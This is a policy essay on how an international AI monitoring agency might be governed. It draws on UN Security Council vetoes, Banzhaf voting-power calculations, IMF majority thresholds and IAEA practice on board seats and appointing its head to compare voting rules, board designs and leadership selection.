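A UN Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against, under the UN Charter article quoted in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, whereas in the EU an abstention counts as a vote against. In 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2504 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security* from The Procedure of the UN Security Council. A great power can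 therefore let a decision through without endorsing it, which would be useful in an AI agency too.

The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, according to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024). The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully. But a permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself, where its conflict of interest is greatest.

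In September 2026 the Council voted on a United States proposal to keep a panel of independent experts monitoring Iran's compliance with UN sanctions for another year. This monitoring is close to the work an AI agency would do. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had triggered the return of the sanctions, and the panel with them, a year earlier. Eleven members voted in favour of the extension and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but China and Russia vetoed it, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

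The panel had never started work. Council members couldn't agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, and China and Russia had rejected eight experts put forward by the UN Secretariat, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). These disputes over appointments had disabled the panel before the formal veto ended it. An AI agency could end up without inspectors in the same way if its charter restricted vetoes over inspections but still allowed them over appointments.

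China and Russia deny obstructing anything. In their view, the sanctions had expired in October 2025, so there was nothing to monitor. The American representative argued that the experts would have exposed prohibited defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. The voting rule determined whether the experts could investigate, though a voting rule can't settle that disagreement.

The week before, China and Russia had also opposed holding a briefing on the committee's work. The Council approved the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'*. The same count was enough for the Council to discuss monitoring but not to renew it.

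The General Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto, and it debated this one on 1 October. It can't overturn a veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), so the main consequence for China and Russia was some public criticism.

States can also get around a veto. After Russia's veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, a group of countries set up their own monitoring team, and the Associated Press mentions a similar team as one option for Iran. Such a team would be a poor substitute for monitoring by an AI agency, because a team of American allies could not enter Chinese data centres and China could easily dismiss its reports.

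### Measuring voting power

A member's vote share can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose that member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and that a proposal needs 51 votes. B and C have equal influence despite their very different vote shares, because A can pass a proposal with the support of either one, and B and C together have only 50 votes.

The *Banzhaf index* gives a different answer. It takes every possible combination of members who might vote in favour, and finds the members that are *critical*, meaning that the proposal would pass with their votes but fail without them. A member's index is its share of all these critical positions:

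**Banzhaf index = number of times the member is critical ÷ number of times all members are critical, added together**

| Members voting in favour | Votes | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | Passes | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Passes | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes | A |
| B and C | 50 | Fails | None |
| Any one member alone | 50 or fewer | Fails | None |

When all three vote in favour, B could drop out and leave 51 votes, and C could drop out and leave 99, so only A is critical. Altogether, A is critical three times and B and C once each, for a total of five. Their indices are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so B has no more power than C despite having 49 times as many votes.

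If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C can no longer pass anything together, so every winning combination needs both A and B. A and B then have an index of 1/2 each, and C's index falls to zero because its vote can no longer change any outcome.

The index has the same weakness as Penrose's argument for square-root votes. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although Japan will side with the United States more often than Russia will. The index is therefore much more useful for finding out what a charter makes possible than for predicting how members will vote.

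### Why the IMF's biggest member looks weak at 85%

Petróczy calculates the index for all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors, which usually decides by a simple majority but needs 85% for some major decisions.

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% | 0.03% |
| Voting power at 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% | 0.03% |
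| Voting power at 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 0.05% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has a considerably larger share of the voting power than of the votes. The other members are much smaller, and if they vote independently, their votes for and against tend to cancel out, so the American vote often decides the outcome. In an extreme example from Petróczy, one member has 20% of the votes and 200 equal members share the rest. At the same threshold, the large member has 97.7% of the voting power.

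With an 85% majority, the United States can block any decision alone, yet its index is the same as Germany's because the index measures a member's share of all the critical positions. Nearly everyone has to vote in favour to reach 85%, and most combinations that reach it have few votes to spare. The United States is critical in all of them, but Japan, China and Germany are critical in nearly all of them too, since losing 5 or 6 points would usually defeat the proposal. With so many members critical at the same time, each has only a small share of the total.

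The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the American veto is weak. One way to measure a veto is by the fraction of *winning* combinations in which a member is critical, which the sociologist James Coleman called the power to prevent action. With an 85% majority requirement, that fraction is 100% for the United States. A government assessing a draft charter should ask for both numbers.

Petróczy finds that power matches vote share most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power, almost exactly its share of the votes. But only 26% of combinations could pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority. Negotiators who can't agree to change the vote shares could still change the balance of power by moving the threshold.

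Petróczy cites an earlier study of an IMF amendment that reduced the vote shares of 38 countries but raised their voting power. Governments that fight for another tenth of a percentage point of the vote might therefore be seeking a change that would reduce their voting power.

The IMF requires high majorities for more than changes to its constitution. It needs 70% of the votes to set its interest charges and 85% to change quotas or sell gold, according to the IMF (2016). Reforming its executive board after 2010 required approval from three-fifths of its members holding 85% of the votes. By April 2015 most members had approved, but the reform was still waiting for the United States, which had 16.75% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The United States held up the reform for years without needing to vote against it. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment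 of the Articles of Agreement on Reform* records that 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the reform by late January 2016.

### A board with ten voting groups

The following example applies these rules to an AI agency by dividing the 193 UN members into ten groups, each of which casts its votes together. The United States, China, India and Japan each form their own group, and the 27 EU countries form another. The remaining groups are Africa (54 states), Latin America and the Caribbean (33), the Middle East with the Caucasus and Central Asia (22), other Asian and Pacific states (35), and other European states with Canada (18). This grouping only illustrates the arithmetic, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, would be unlikely to agree to vote together.

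The output shares use the IMF's October 2025 projections for 2026, which put world output at $123.6 trillion (Коваленко, *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*). The regional population and output figures are rounded estimates, and those for other Asian and Pacific states include Taiwan, which has no UN seat.

The compute figures for the United States and China come from Epoch AI. The Indian figure comes from a Hindi-language explainer by ABP Live, which doesn't name a source for it, and the EU figure comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The other six groups share the rest, roughly 12%.

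| Group | One vote per state | Population | Output | Half population, half output | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.5% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 16.9% | about 10% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 25.7% | 15.0% | 72% |
| Other Asia and Pacific | 18.1% | 16.9% | 9.3% | 13.1% | part of the 12% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 5.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% | under 5% |
| Africa | 28.0% | 19.1% | 2.6% | 10.9% | part of the 12% |
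| India | 0.5% | 17.8% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 17.1% | 8.1% | 6.0% | 7.0% | part of the 12% |
| Other Europe and Canada | 9.3% | 4.1% | 9.2% | 6.6% | part of the 12% |
| Middle East, Caucasus and Central Asia | 11.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.5% | part of the 12% |
| Japan | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 2.5% | part of the 12% |

The half-and-half column uses the mixed formula with equal weights on population and output and no equal share for each state. Under this rule the United States and China together hold 31.8% of the votes, just short of being able to block a two-thirds decision, which would take more than 33.3%. On the other bases their joint share ranges from 1% with one vote per state to 82% if votes are allocated by compute.

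With ten groups, there are 1,024 possible combinations of votes for and against. The next table uses the half-and-half shares.

| Threshold | Who can block | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | At least four groups together | 512 (50%) |
| Two-thirds | At least three groups together, such as the United States, China and Japan | 176 (17%) |
| 85% | China alone, the United States with any other group, or various other pairs | 20 (2%) |
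| Consensus | Any group alone | 1 (0.1%) |

With a 50% threshold, the United States and China would need at least two other groups to block a proposal. With a two-thirds threshold, any one other group would be enough. The other eight groups could outvote the two countries with their combined 68.2%, but losing even Japan would leave them short. With an 85% threshold, the board could hardly decide anything even slightly controversial.

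China would have a veto at 85% because it has more than 15% of the votes. The United States, with 14.95% before rounding, would just miss one, by a margin much too small to rely on. It would gain a veto if its share of world output rose from 25.7% to just over 25.8%. It would also gain one if South Africa did not join, since every other member's share of the votes would rise.

Whether the United States has a veto could depend on the publication date of the data. By April 2026, the IMF had raised its estimate of American output in 2026 from $31.8 trillion to $32.38 trillion, according to Upstox. The newer figures would give the United States a veto unless the IMF's estimate of world output also rose by more than about 1.5%. Measuring output at purchasing power parity would instead lower the American vote share to roughly 9%. If negotiators want to give one of these countries a veto, they should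 write it into the charter. Otherwise, a threshold of 80% would leave some room for the shares to move without creating a veto.

Voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, is much closer to vote share here than at the IMF because no group is much larger than all the others. China has 17.6% of the voting power at a simple majority, 16.6% at two-thirds and 14.3% at 85%, while the United States has 15.6%, 15.3% and 12.9%. If the 189 states in the multi-country groups voted separately, the large countries would gain power at a simple majority, as the United States does at the IMF. Small states can therefore limit the power of large ones by voting together, though each has to give up some control over how its group votes.

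The index also shows that the American near-veto would be worth little. China is critical in all 20 combinations that pass at 85%. The United States is critical in 18, and so is the group of other Asian and Pacific states, although it has fewer votes.

Requiring a double majority, of both votes and states, would change which groups can pass decisions more than raising the threshold would. The United States, China, India, Japan, the EU and the group of other European states with Canada have 63.5% of the half-and-half votes but only 49 of the 193 states. The other four groups have 144 states but only 36.5% of the votes. If every decision needed a double majority, neither side could pass anything without some support from the other. Petróczy mentions that two political scientists, David Rapkin and Jonathan Strand, recommended a similar rule for the IMF in 2006.

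If votes were allocated by compute, the United States could pass any proposal alone under a simple majority or two-thirds rule. At an 85% threshold it would need partners, and China's support would bring it only to 82%. With everyone except China it would reach 90%, so China would have no veto. That result depends on the data used, however. Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, which covered large AI clusters, gave China 15% of world performance, which would put it right at the edge of a veto. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data on such clusters as a lower bound because so little is known about China's facilities.

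### Matching the majority to the decision

According to Forethought, the IAEA's board decides most questions by a simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget and choose a Director General. An AI agency could also require different majorities for different decisions, and it should specify what happens if a vote fails. The following combination of rules would avoid most of the problems above.

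| Decision | Rule | If there is no majority |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent inspection | It goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it; the suspected state has no vote | Inspectors enter |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds, falling to 60% after 60 days | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation |
| Technical limits | A majority of both states and weighted votes | The limit tightens on a schedule fixed in the charter |
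| Treaty changes | Three-fifths of states and 80% of weighted votes | The treaty stays as it is |

**Urgent inspections** can't wait for a coalition to form. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one state demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither state takes part in that vote.

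Suppose the agency's staff want to inspect an American data centre under the half-and-half rule. Without the United States, the board has 85 of the original 100 votes. If stopping the inspection took three-quarters of those votes, China and one medium-sized partner, such as the Middle Eastern and Central Asian group, could ensure it went ahead. The United States would reasonably fear that China might use this to look for secrets. If a simple majority could stop the inspection, China would need at least three other groups on its side. The same is true in reverse when the data centre is Chinese, so a simple majority seems the better choice here.

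A drawback of this default is that inspectors would enter even if the board were evenly split, and a company might have to expose valuable secrets over what turned out to be sloppy record-keeping. In the earlier case of the 2.5 million unexplained chip-hours, that drawback seems worth accepting, because the evidence might not survive a month of negotiation.

**The annual budget** is where a minority could do the most damage without much publicity. Budgets commonly need a two-thirds majority, which protects the members that pay most. But if a failed vote left the agency with no money, the United States, China and any partner could threaten to shut it down each year. Continuing the old budget after a failed vote would remove that threat, but it would also let a minority stop the agency from growing along with the industry it monitors.

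Intelsat's early rules partly addressed this. Important decisions without unanimous support needed the votes of the United States and of other members with 12.5% of the total. For some of these decisions, including the budget, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so that European members couldn't delay them indefinitely. If an AI agency lowered its required majority from two-thirds to 60%, the United States and China would need a partner with more than 8% of the votes to keep blocking a decision. Japan would no longer be enough, but the EU or India would.

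**Technical limits** affect both the countries that build frontier AI and those that only bear the risk, so a double majority suits them. The default when members can't agree is especially important here, because a fixed compute limit gets looser every year as better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of chips. If the old limit stays in force, members that want looser rules can get them by doing nothing. A limit that tightens on a schedule would force those members to seek a majority.

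The schedule could be badly wrong and might forbid harmless research. But members with AI companies would then have a strong reason to bring evidence to the board, which could correct the limit by a vote.

**Treaty changes** should be hard to make, because states need to know what they have signed. But a threshold as high as 85% is risky because, as at the IMF, a single member with over 15% of the votes can block a change. At 80%, neither the United States nor China could block an amendment alone, but the two could do so together. Each would probably prefer its own veto, which MIRI's draft agreement would give them.

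These rules treat all members of a group alike, but a real agency might not. The International Seabed Authority, for instance, also requires majorities within separate chambers of its council.

### How deadlock and capture would appear in the voting record

A deadlocked board can't use its powers, while a captured one uses them for the benefit of a few members. Either may issue few findings against powerful states, so the number of findings isn't enough to tell them apart.

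The clearest sign of deadlock is a proposal that wins a majority and still fails, as the Iran panel proposal did with 11 votes. If this happens repeatedly, the threshold is too high or members are abusing their vetoes. Other signs appear before any vote, such as vacant posts, committees without a chair, and requests that the board keeps postponing. The Iran panel had most of these problems months before the veto.

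A record with no failed votes can also hide deadlock. Russia and China urged the United States not to put its proposal to a vote, and a more cautious government might have agreed. The IMF reform of 2010 was stuck for years without a failed vote. But formal votes are rare on the IMF's and World Bank's boards, which usually look for agreement first, so a lack of votes doesn't prove that a board is stuck. The agency should publish every request for a decision, with the date it arrived and what became of it.

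A captured board may pass proposals quickly and by large majorities. The sign of capture is that the result depends on whom it affects. Suppose the technical staff ask for 20 inspections in the leading AI states and 20 elsewhere. If the board approves 5 in the leading states and 6 elsewhere, and most of the rest fail despite majority support, the board is deadlocked. If it approves 3 in the leading states and 19 elsewhere, someone is protecting the leading states.

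Always being on the winning side is weaker evidence that a member has captured the board, because its government might hold moderate views or be good at persuading others. It is more suspicious when small states change their votes soon after receiving aid or access to chips, or when the board keeps rejecting its own staff's advice about one country.

Unfairness is hardest to detect when the staff have learned what the board will refuse. If the head never asks to inspect an American or Chinese data centre, the board will never have to say no, and its record will look fair. To catch this, outsiders would need to compare the votes with the technical staff's original list of anomalies, including those the head decided not to pursue.

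## Filling the board and choosing the agency's head

A large vote share does little for a government that has no seat on the board, or whose concerns the agency's head never brings to a vote. Seats and leadership are therefore separate choices from vote shares. A charter could give India a tenth of the votes without a permanent seat, or let a Norwegian run an agency in which Norway has hardly any votes.

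### Permanent seats, turns and shared seats

A *permanent seat* guarantees a country a place at every meeting. The United States and China have the best claim to one, because most inspections would take place on their territory. But on a board of fixed size, each permanent seat leaves one fewer for everyone else.

Other countries usually take turns on the board. Suppose that Africa's 54 states elect four board members for two-year terms. Two seats open each year, so a state that waits its turn serves for two years in every 27. Since AI capabilities change at least every two years or so, a government could miss a dozen generations of the technology between terms.

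In a constituency, several states share one seat and cast their votes together. The IMF's largest members each have their own director, while smaller members form groups that each elect one. World Bank directors can't split their group's votes, according to Forethought. If an AI agency copied this rule for a single African constituency, and 30 of its states supported an inspection while 24 opposed it, their director would cast all of Africa's votes in favour.

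A small state that mainly wants to be heard is probably better off in a constituency, whose director attends every meeting and can read out the state's objections, while one that wants to change a result occasionally is better off with its own turn on the board. The charter could also let directors split their votes, although a group that splits its vote has less to bargain with.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest a council of 40 states serving three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to any country. Leading AI states would rely on a norm that the other states elect them. Such a norm may be enough for a council that approves experts and reports, but it would be a risky basis for an agency that orders inspections, because a similar understanding at the IAEA failed at the first election.

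### How the IAEA fills its board

The twelve countries that drafted the IAEA's statute in 1956 had an unwritten understanding that one of the board's three seats not tied to a region would go to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco stood for it in 1957 and lost, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board. In 1961 the assembly approved two more elected seats to guarantee the region a fair share, but elected no African state at the same session. The board eventually invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend with every right except a vote, an arrangement some members called "second-class membership".

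The board now has 35 members, and the IAEA statute sets out in Article VI how they get there.

| Seats | Number | Who fills them | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials | 10 | The outgoing board | One year, renewable |
| The most advanced country in each region that has none of those ten | 3 in practice | The outgoing board | One year, renewable |
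| Regional seats: Latin America 5, Western Europe 4, Africa 4, Eastern Europe 3, Middle East and South Asia 2, South-East Asia and the Pacific 1, Far East 1 | 20 | The assembly | Two years, with no immediate re-election |
| Floating seats, each shared by three regions | 2 | The assembly | Two years |

Each member has one vote. The 13 designated members can't pass anything alone, but together they could block the budget or the appointment of a head, both of which need a two-thirds majority. They include rivals such as the United States, Russia and China, so they rarely have a reason to vote as a bloc. Elected members also vote on the most serious cases, such as whether Iran has cooperated with inspectors. Angola, Honduras and nine other states joined the board in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026), and each has the same vote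 on Iran as the United States.

An AI agency could usefully copy the rule that gives the most advanced country in each region a board seat. Africa and Latin America would then each have a technically capable member, even though neither has a company that builds frontier AI.

The weakness is that the outgoing board decides which states are "most advanced", so the designated members in effect renew their own seats. The United States itself called them "de facto permanent members" in 1969, and Iran has complained about this since 2015.

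The statute contains no test for settling the matter. In 1956 Egypt asked that countries claiming nuclear superiority be required to prove it. A working group in 1988 compared six ways of sharing out the seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research, production of raw materials, and financial contribution. It concluded that looking for a single ideal factor was futile. Experts tried again in the 1990s and broadly agreed on a list of criteria, but not on how much each should count.

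An AI board would have the same trouble below the top two places. The Netherlands, for example, could claim a place as a supplier to the chip industry. Belgium, a uranium producer, similarly argued in 1956 that the International Atomic Energy Agency couldn't exist without its suppliers. That agency's original statute set aside two seats for countries that produced nuclear raw materials.

### Why the board stopped growing

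The first board had 23 members. Members last enlarged the board to make room for China, through an amendment adopted in 1984 that took effect in 1990. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had asked for more seats in 1977, when they waited over nine years on average between terms and countries in other regions waited less than six. They still have not received the additional seats.

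The United States opposed a bigger board in the 1980s for reasons that would also apply to an AI agency. It argued that a board of 44 members would have more trouble reaching consensus, cost more and put more pressure on the chair. Italy and its co-sponsors replied that enlargement would bring in more medium-sized countries and make the board more transparent.

In 1999 the assembly finally approved a board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. Two conditions have kept the amendment from taking effect:

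- Two-thirds of all members must formally accept it. By 2025 only 68 had done so, and the target had risen to 120 because new members kept joining. The IAEA now has 182 members, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), so the target is 122. At the pace since 2017, about one acceptance a year, it would take until about 2080.
- The board and the assembly must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that puts every member in a region. Arab states would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group, and no list exists that anyone will publish.

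Without a list of members, a regional group can refuse to admit a country. In 2023, 17 members belonged to no region and so couldn't stand for election. Kazakhstan had been trying to join one for about 30 years. It got into the Far East group in 2025, after it threatened to run against the Philippines for a seat the Philippines was due to take. Twelve countries are still outside every group.

An AI agency could avoid most of these problems by naming each country's region in the charter and basing the required number of acceptances on the membership at the time of the vote. It could also let the assembly enlarge the board without national ratification, though the leading AI states might see that as a way to dilute their influence. The 1988 working group did achieve one modest reform, opening two of the board's committees to non-members, which the board could do on its own authority.

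### How the IAEA appoints its head

The IAEA's board appoints the Director General for four years by a two-thirds majority, and the assembly has to approve the choice. Any member may nominate a candidate, who doesn't have to be one of its own citizens. *The IAEA* (Rauf, 2019), written by a former senior official there, describes the procedure the board adopted in August 2019, which follows practice dating from 1997. The board first looks for consensus through informal polls. If there is none, members vote in rounds, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out each time. The last two have up to three more rounds to reach two-thirds. If neither does, the board takes a yes-or-no vote on the candidate with more votes and then, if necessary, on the other. If both fail, the board asks for new nominations.

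This happened at the IAEA in March 2009. Yukiya Amano of Japan got 22 votes with one abstention, which left him one vote short of two-thirds, and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa got 15, according to NucNet's *IAEA invites new candidates for post of director general* (2009). Amano won in July, after a third candidate joined the race.

The two-thirds rule can change who wins as well as delay the result. In one ballot in October 2019, Cornel Feruta of Romania led Rafael Grossi of Argentina by 17 votes to 16, by the IAEA count, so a simple-majority rule would have favoured Feruta. World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general* reports that Grossi later won with 24 votes, the minimum for two-thirds of a 35-member board.

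Rauf thinks the yes-or-no votes encourage backroom deals, because everyone knows how many votes the leader still needs. He writes that the process may have become open to vote swaps between organisations, promises of senior posts, and government loans. UN inspectors reported in 2009 hearing allegations of similar favours in other UN bodies. Rauf wants the board to ban such deals and hold the last rounds of voting without a break.

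The International Atomic Energy Agency has no formal limit on its head's nationality. The first head was an American, and the Cold War rivals then agreed that the next should come from a neutral country, so Swedes ran the agency for the following 36 years. This is a promising precedent for an AI monitoring agency that would have to inspect both the United States and China.

The IAEA also doesn't limit how many terms its head can serve, although its records show that in the early 1990s developing countries asked for a maximum of eight years. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit also recommended a limit of two terms. An AI agency should probably go further and allow only one, since a head who needs the board's votes again has a reason not to offend its members.

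Removal is the hardest part to get right, because a board should be able to dismiss a corrupt or incompetent head but not one whose findings are unwelcome. In 2002 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, removed its head, José Bustani, under pressure from the US government. Rauf calls their grounds political and irrational. He argues that the head of the IAEA should take instructions from the board on policy and money but not on whether a state has broken the rules. An AI agency's charter could protect its head's freedom to make such findings by requiring independent judges to confirm misconduct or incapacity before any vote on removal.

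### The World Bank and IMF compared with the UN

By custom, an American runs the World Bank and a European runs the IMF. This custom began partly by accident. The economist John Maynard Keynes had expected Harry Dexter White, a US Treasury official, to run the IMF, according to the Center for Global Development's *Time, Gentlemen, Please*. Washington backed an American for the World Bank instead, partly because some suspected White of being a communist.

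No rule requires the IMF's head to be European or the World Bank's to be American. The IMF's board can choose a Managing Director by a simple majority of votes cast, and it must draw up a shortlist "without geographic preferences" if there are more than three candidates, according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Managing Director (MD) Selection* (2024). The custom survives because the two sides trade votes. Europe supports the American candidate at the World Bank, and the United States supports the European at the IMF, as the Bretton Woods Project's *What is the gentleman’s agreement* (2019) describes. In 2024 the IMF's board reappointed Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian and the only candidate, by consensus.

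In 2026 IMF members agreed in the Diriyah principles that the choice of the fund's head should be open, transparent and based on merit. THISDAY's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process* (2026) reports that analysts see this as a breakthrough, but the World Bank's experience gives reason to doubt it. According to Devex's *The World Bank presidential race heats up*, the bank's board adopted similar principles in 2011 and held its first contested race in 2012. The post still went to an American. Such principles won't stop the United States and Europe from trading support for each other's candidates as long as they have enough votes between them.

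The UN's rules allow a much wider choice of Secretary-General, but they don't guarantee an appointment. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, which makes the appointment and has never rejected a recommendation. The candidate needs the Council's usual nine votes and no veto. By tradition the job rotates between regions, and it is Latin America's turn. Many governments also want a woman to hold the job for the first time.

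António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Council had not agreed on a successor. According to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes for and 4 against in the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, with two permanent members opposed. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 for and 5 against, with one permanent member opposed. Grossi had 7 for and 8 against, with three permanent members opposed.

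The UN Charter has no procedure for a vacancy in the Secretary-General's post, according to Fakti's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* (2026). Diplomats are discussing extending Guterres's term or appointing an acting head, and there are precedents for both. In 1950 the Assembly extended Trygve Lie's term by three years over Soviet opposition. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died and the Council couldn't agree on a successor, the Assembly appointed U Thant acting Secretary-General.

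Grossi's candidacy raises a further problem for any inspection agency. He stayed in charge of the IAEA during the campaign, while Grynspan stepped back from her own UN post, according to The Standard's *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026). Each of the five permanent members could block his promotion, and all five sit on the board that oversees him. This doesn't show that he treated any of them more gently, but an AI agency could prevent such doubts by barring its head from seeking another international post while in office.

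The United States and China might be tempted to split the top posts between them, as the United States and Europe have by custom at the World Bank and IMF. An American could run the agency while a Chinese official ran its inspections, or the reverse. This would avoid the UN's deadlock and give each country a senior official placed to watch the other. But other countries would have no real say in either appointment, and the two could keep the arrangement going for decades without writing it down.

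### Control without votes

Suppose a government loses the vote on the head. It can still influence what the agency does through the agenda, staff, money and information.

Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Director General drafts the board's agenda in consultation with the chair, and the Director General's staff write the papers. The board can't vote on a proposal that costs money until the Director General has reported on the cost. But any member state can add an item to the agenda, and the Director General must urgently report any fact that may need the board's attention. The IMF's Managing Director has even more power, because the Managing Director also chairs the board. An AI agency would do better with a separate chair and a rule that lets the head of inspections put an anomaly on the agenda directly.

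Senior posts below the head attract less attention. Dadush and Naím (2012) describe how the World Bank and IMF filled theirs through opaque bargaining over national quotas. Gita Gopinath's departure from the IMF's second-highest post in 2025 revived complaints about American influence over that job. By then, 192 countries had agreed that the IMF should consider drawing its senior managers from more regions, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Gita Gopinath’s departure rekindles debate about US exorbitant influence at IMF* (2025). At the IAEA, Rauf observed that special assistants in the Director General's office had gained influence at the expense of the deputies whose posts the member states had authorised.

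*Seconded experts* work for an agency while their own government or company keeps paying them. An AI agency would be tempted to use many, since it couldn't match the salaries of frontier companies. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take outside instructions, but an engineer who expects to return to Google or Alibaba next year has a reason to favor that company even without instructions. The agency could keep seconded experts away from cases involving their own country or employer, and pay its most important specialists itself.

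Voluntary funding gives donors a similar influence. If a government pays only for research into new chip sensors, the agency will do more of that research and perhaps fewer inspections. The simplest protection is to fund all inspections from compulsory dues and let donors support only training and research.

Secret information is harder to deal with. Under the IAEA's statute, each member shares whatever it judges would be helpful. A country with good spies and satellites can therefore point inspectors towards its rivals and keep quiet about its friends. An AI agency would face the same problem with export records and cloud companies' data, much of which is in American hands. The agency couldn't refuse good tips, but it could record who supplied each one, require some evidence of its own before an inspection, and choose some of its inspections at random.

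### Seats without experts behind them

A former IAEA employee argues in Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* that including officials from poorer countries can hide those countries' lack of real influence. At the IAEA, the writer met senior officials from developing countries that had few scientists in the fields those officials oversaw. The writer fears the same for AI, because most members of the UN's scientific panel have ties to rich countries.

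This is one person's experience, and it mostly concerns staff rather than board members. But the problem could also affect a board. Papers for an ordinary IAEA board meeting may arrive only 72 hours beforehand. The American delegation can send a technical paper to its national laboratories, while a small delegation may have to rely on the agency's own staff or ask an ally how to vote.

A government without experts can obtain some, so a lack of experts is no reason to deny poorer countries seats. The British raised a related objection in 1977, when they doubted that other countries would want the burden of sitting on a larger IAEA board, but the countries asking for the seats evidently did.

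Most existing remedies are slow. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI skills. Morse and colleagues propose a group of experts to help train governments and workers. *Envoy* warns that people who train abroad often don't return, because research funding and career prospects at home are weak.

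A board member facing a vote next month needs help sooner. The agency could pay for an office of engineers who work for the members without large AI industries rather than for the agency's head. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 2% of a $500 million budget. They would need to see the same confidential evidence as the inspectors, which the United States and China might resist. The charter could also require that members receive papers 30 days before any vote that isn't urgent.

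### Two leadership rules and a disputed appointment

The table gives two complete rules that an AI agency might adopt. The weighted rule uses the ten voting groups from the earlier example, with half the votes based on population and half on economic output.

| | Weighted by population and output | Based on AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Ten groups with weighted votes; directors may split them | 15 countries with one vote each: the six with the most compute, and nine elected (three from Africa, three from Asia and the Pacific, two from Latin America and the Caribbean, one from elsewhere) |
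| Nomination | Any member state | Any member state, after which scientists chosen by the assembly cut the list to five |
| Nationality | No citizen of a country with over 10% of the votes | No citizen of the two countries with the most compute |
| Special rights | None | Those two countries may each strike one name from the list |
| Majority | Two-thirds, falling to 60% after 60 days, then approval by most states in the assembly | Ten of 15 votes |
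| If nobody wins | After 120 days, the assembly chooses between the top two | After 60 days, the board chooses between the top two by simple majority |
| Term | Six years, not renewable | Six years, not renewable |
| Removal | Two-thirds, once judges confirm misconduct or incapacity | Ten of 15, on the same condition |

In both cases, a deputy runs the agency until the new head takes over.

Suppose China and most developing countries support a Kenyan engineer who promises more inspections of American data centres. The United States, Japan, the EU and the group made up of Canada and the non-EU European states prefer a Canadian who once worked for an American AI company.

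**Under the weighted rule**, if no director splits a vote, the Kenyan has 64.1% of the votes, just short of two-thirds, and the Canadian has 35.9%. The United States has 60 days to win over at least one of the Kenyan's groups, perhaps by proposing a third candidate. Losing even the smallest group, the Middle East with the Caucasus and Central Asia, would bring the Kenyan down to 58.6%. If the United States fails, the Kenyan wins, and the assembly approves by 146 states to 47.

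Governments representing about 85% of the world's people would support the new head, but the country with 72% of the AI compute would have opposed the appointment. It could delay visas for inspectors, withhold intelligence and pay its dues late, so the Kenyan might find it very hard to keep the promise about American data centres.

**Under the capability rule**, the scientists list the Kenyan, the Canadian, a Brazilian, a Swiss and a South Korean. The United States strikes out the Kenyan and China strikes out the Canadian. The nine elected countries support the Brazilian, and the six with the most compute support the Swiss, whom they expect to be less strict. Nine votes is short of two-thirds, so the deputy takes over when the old head leaves. After 60 days the board holds a run-off, and the Brazilian wins by nine votes to six.

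This result is less fair in one way, because a single government has removed the candidate most of the world wanted. But the power to strike one name is much weaker than a Security Council veto, because neither country can keep the post empty. The Brazilian would also have a better chance of getting inspectors into both countries, since neither could dismiss her as the other's candidate.

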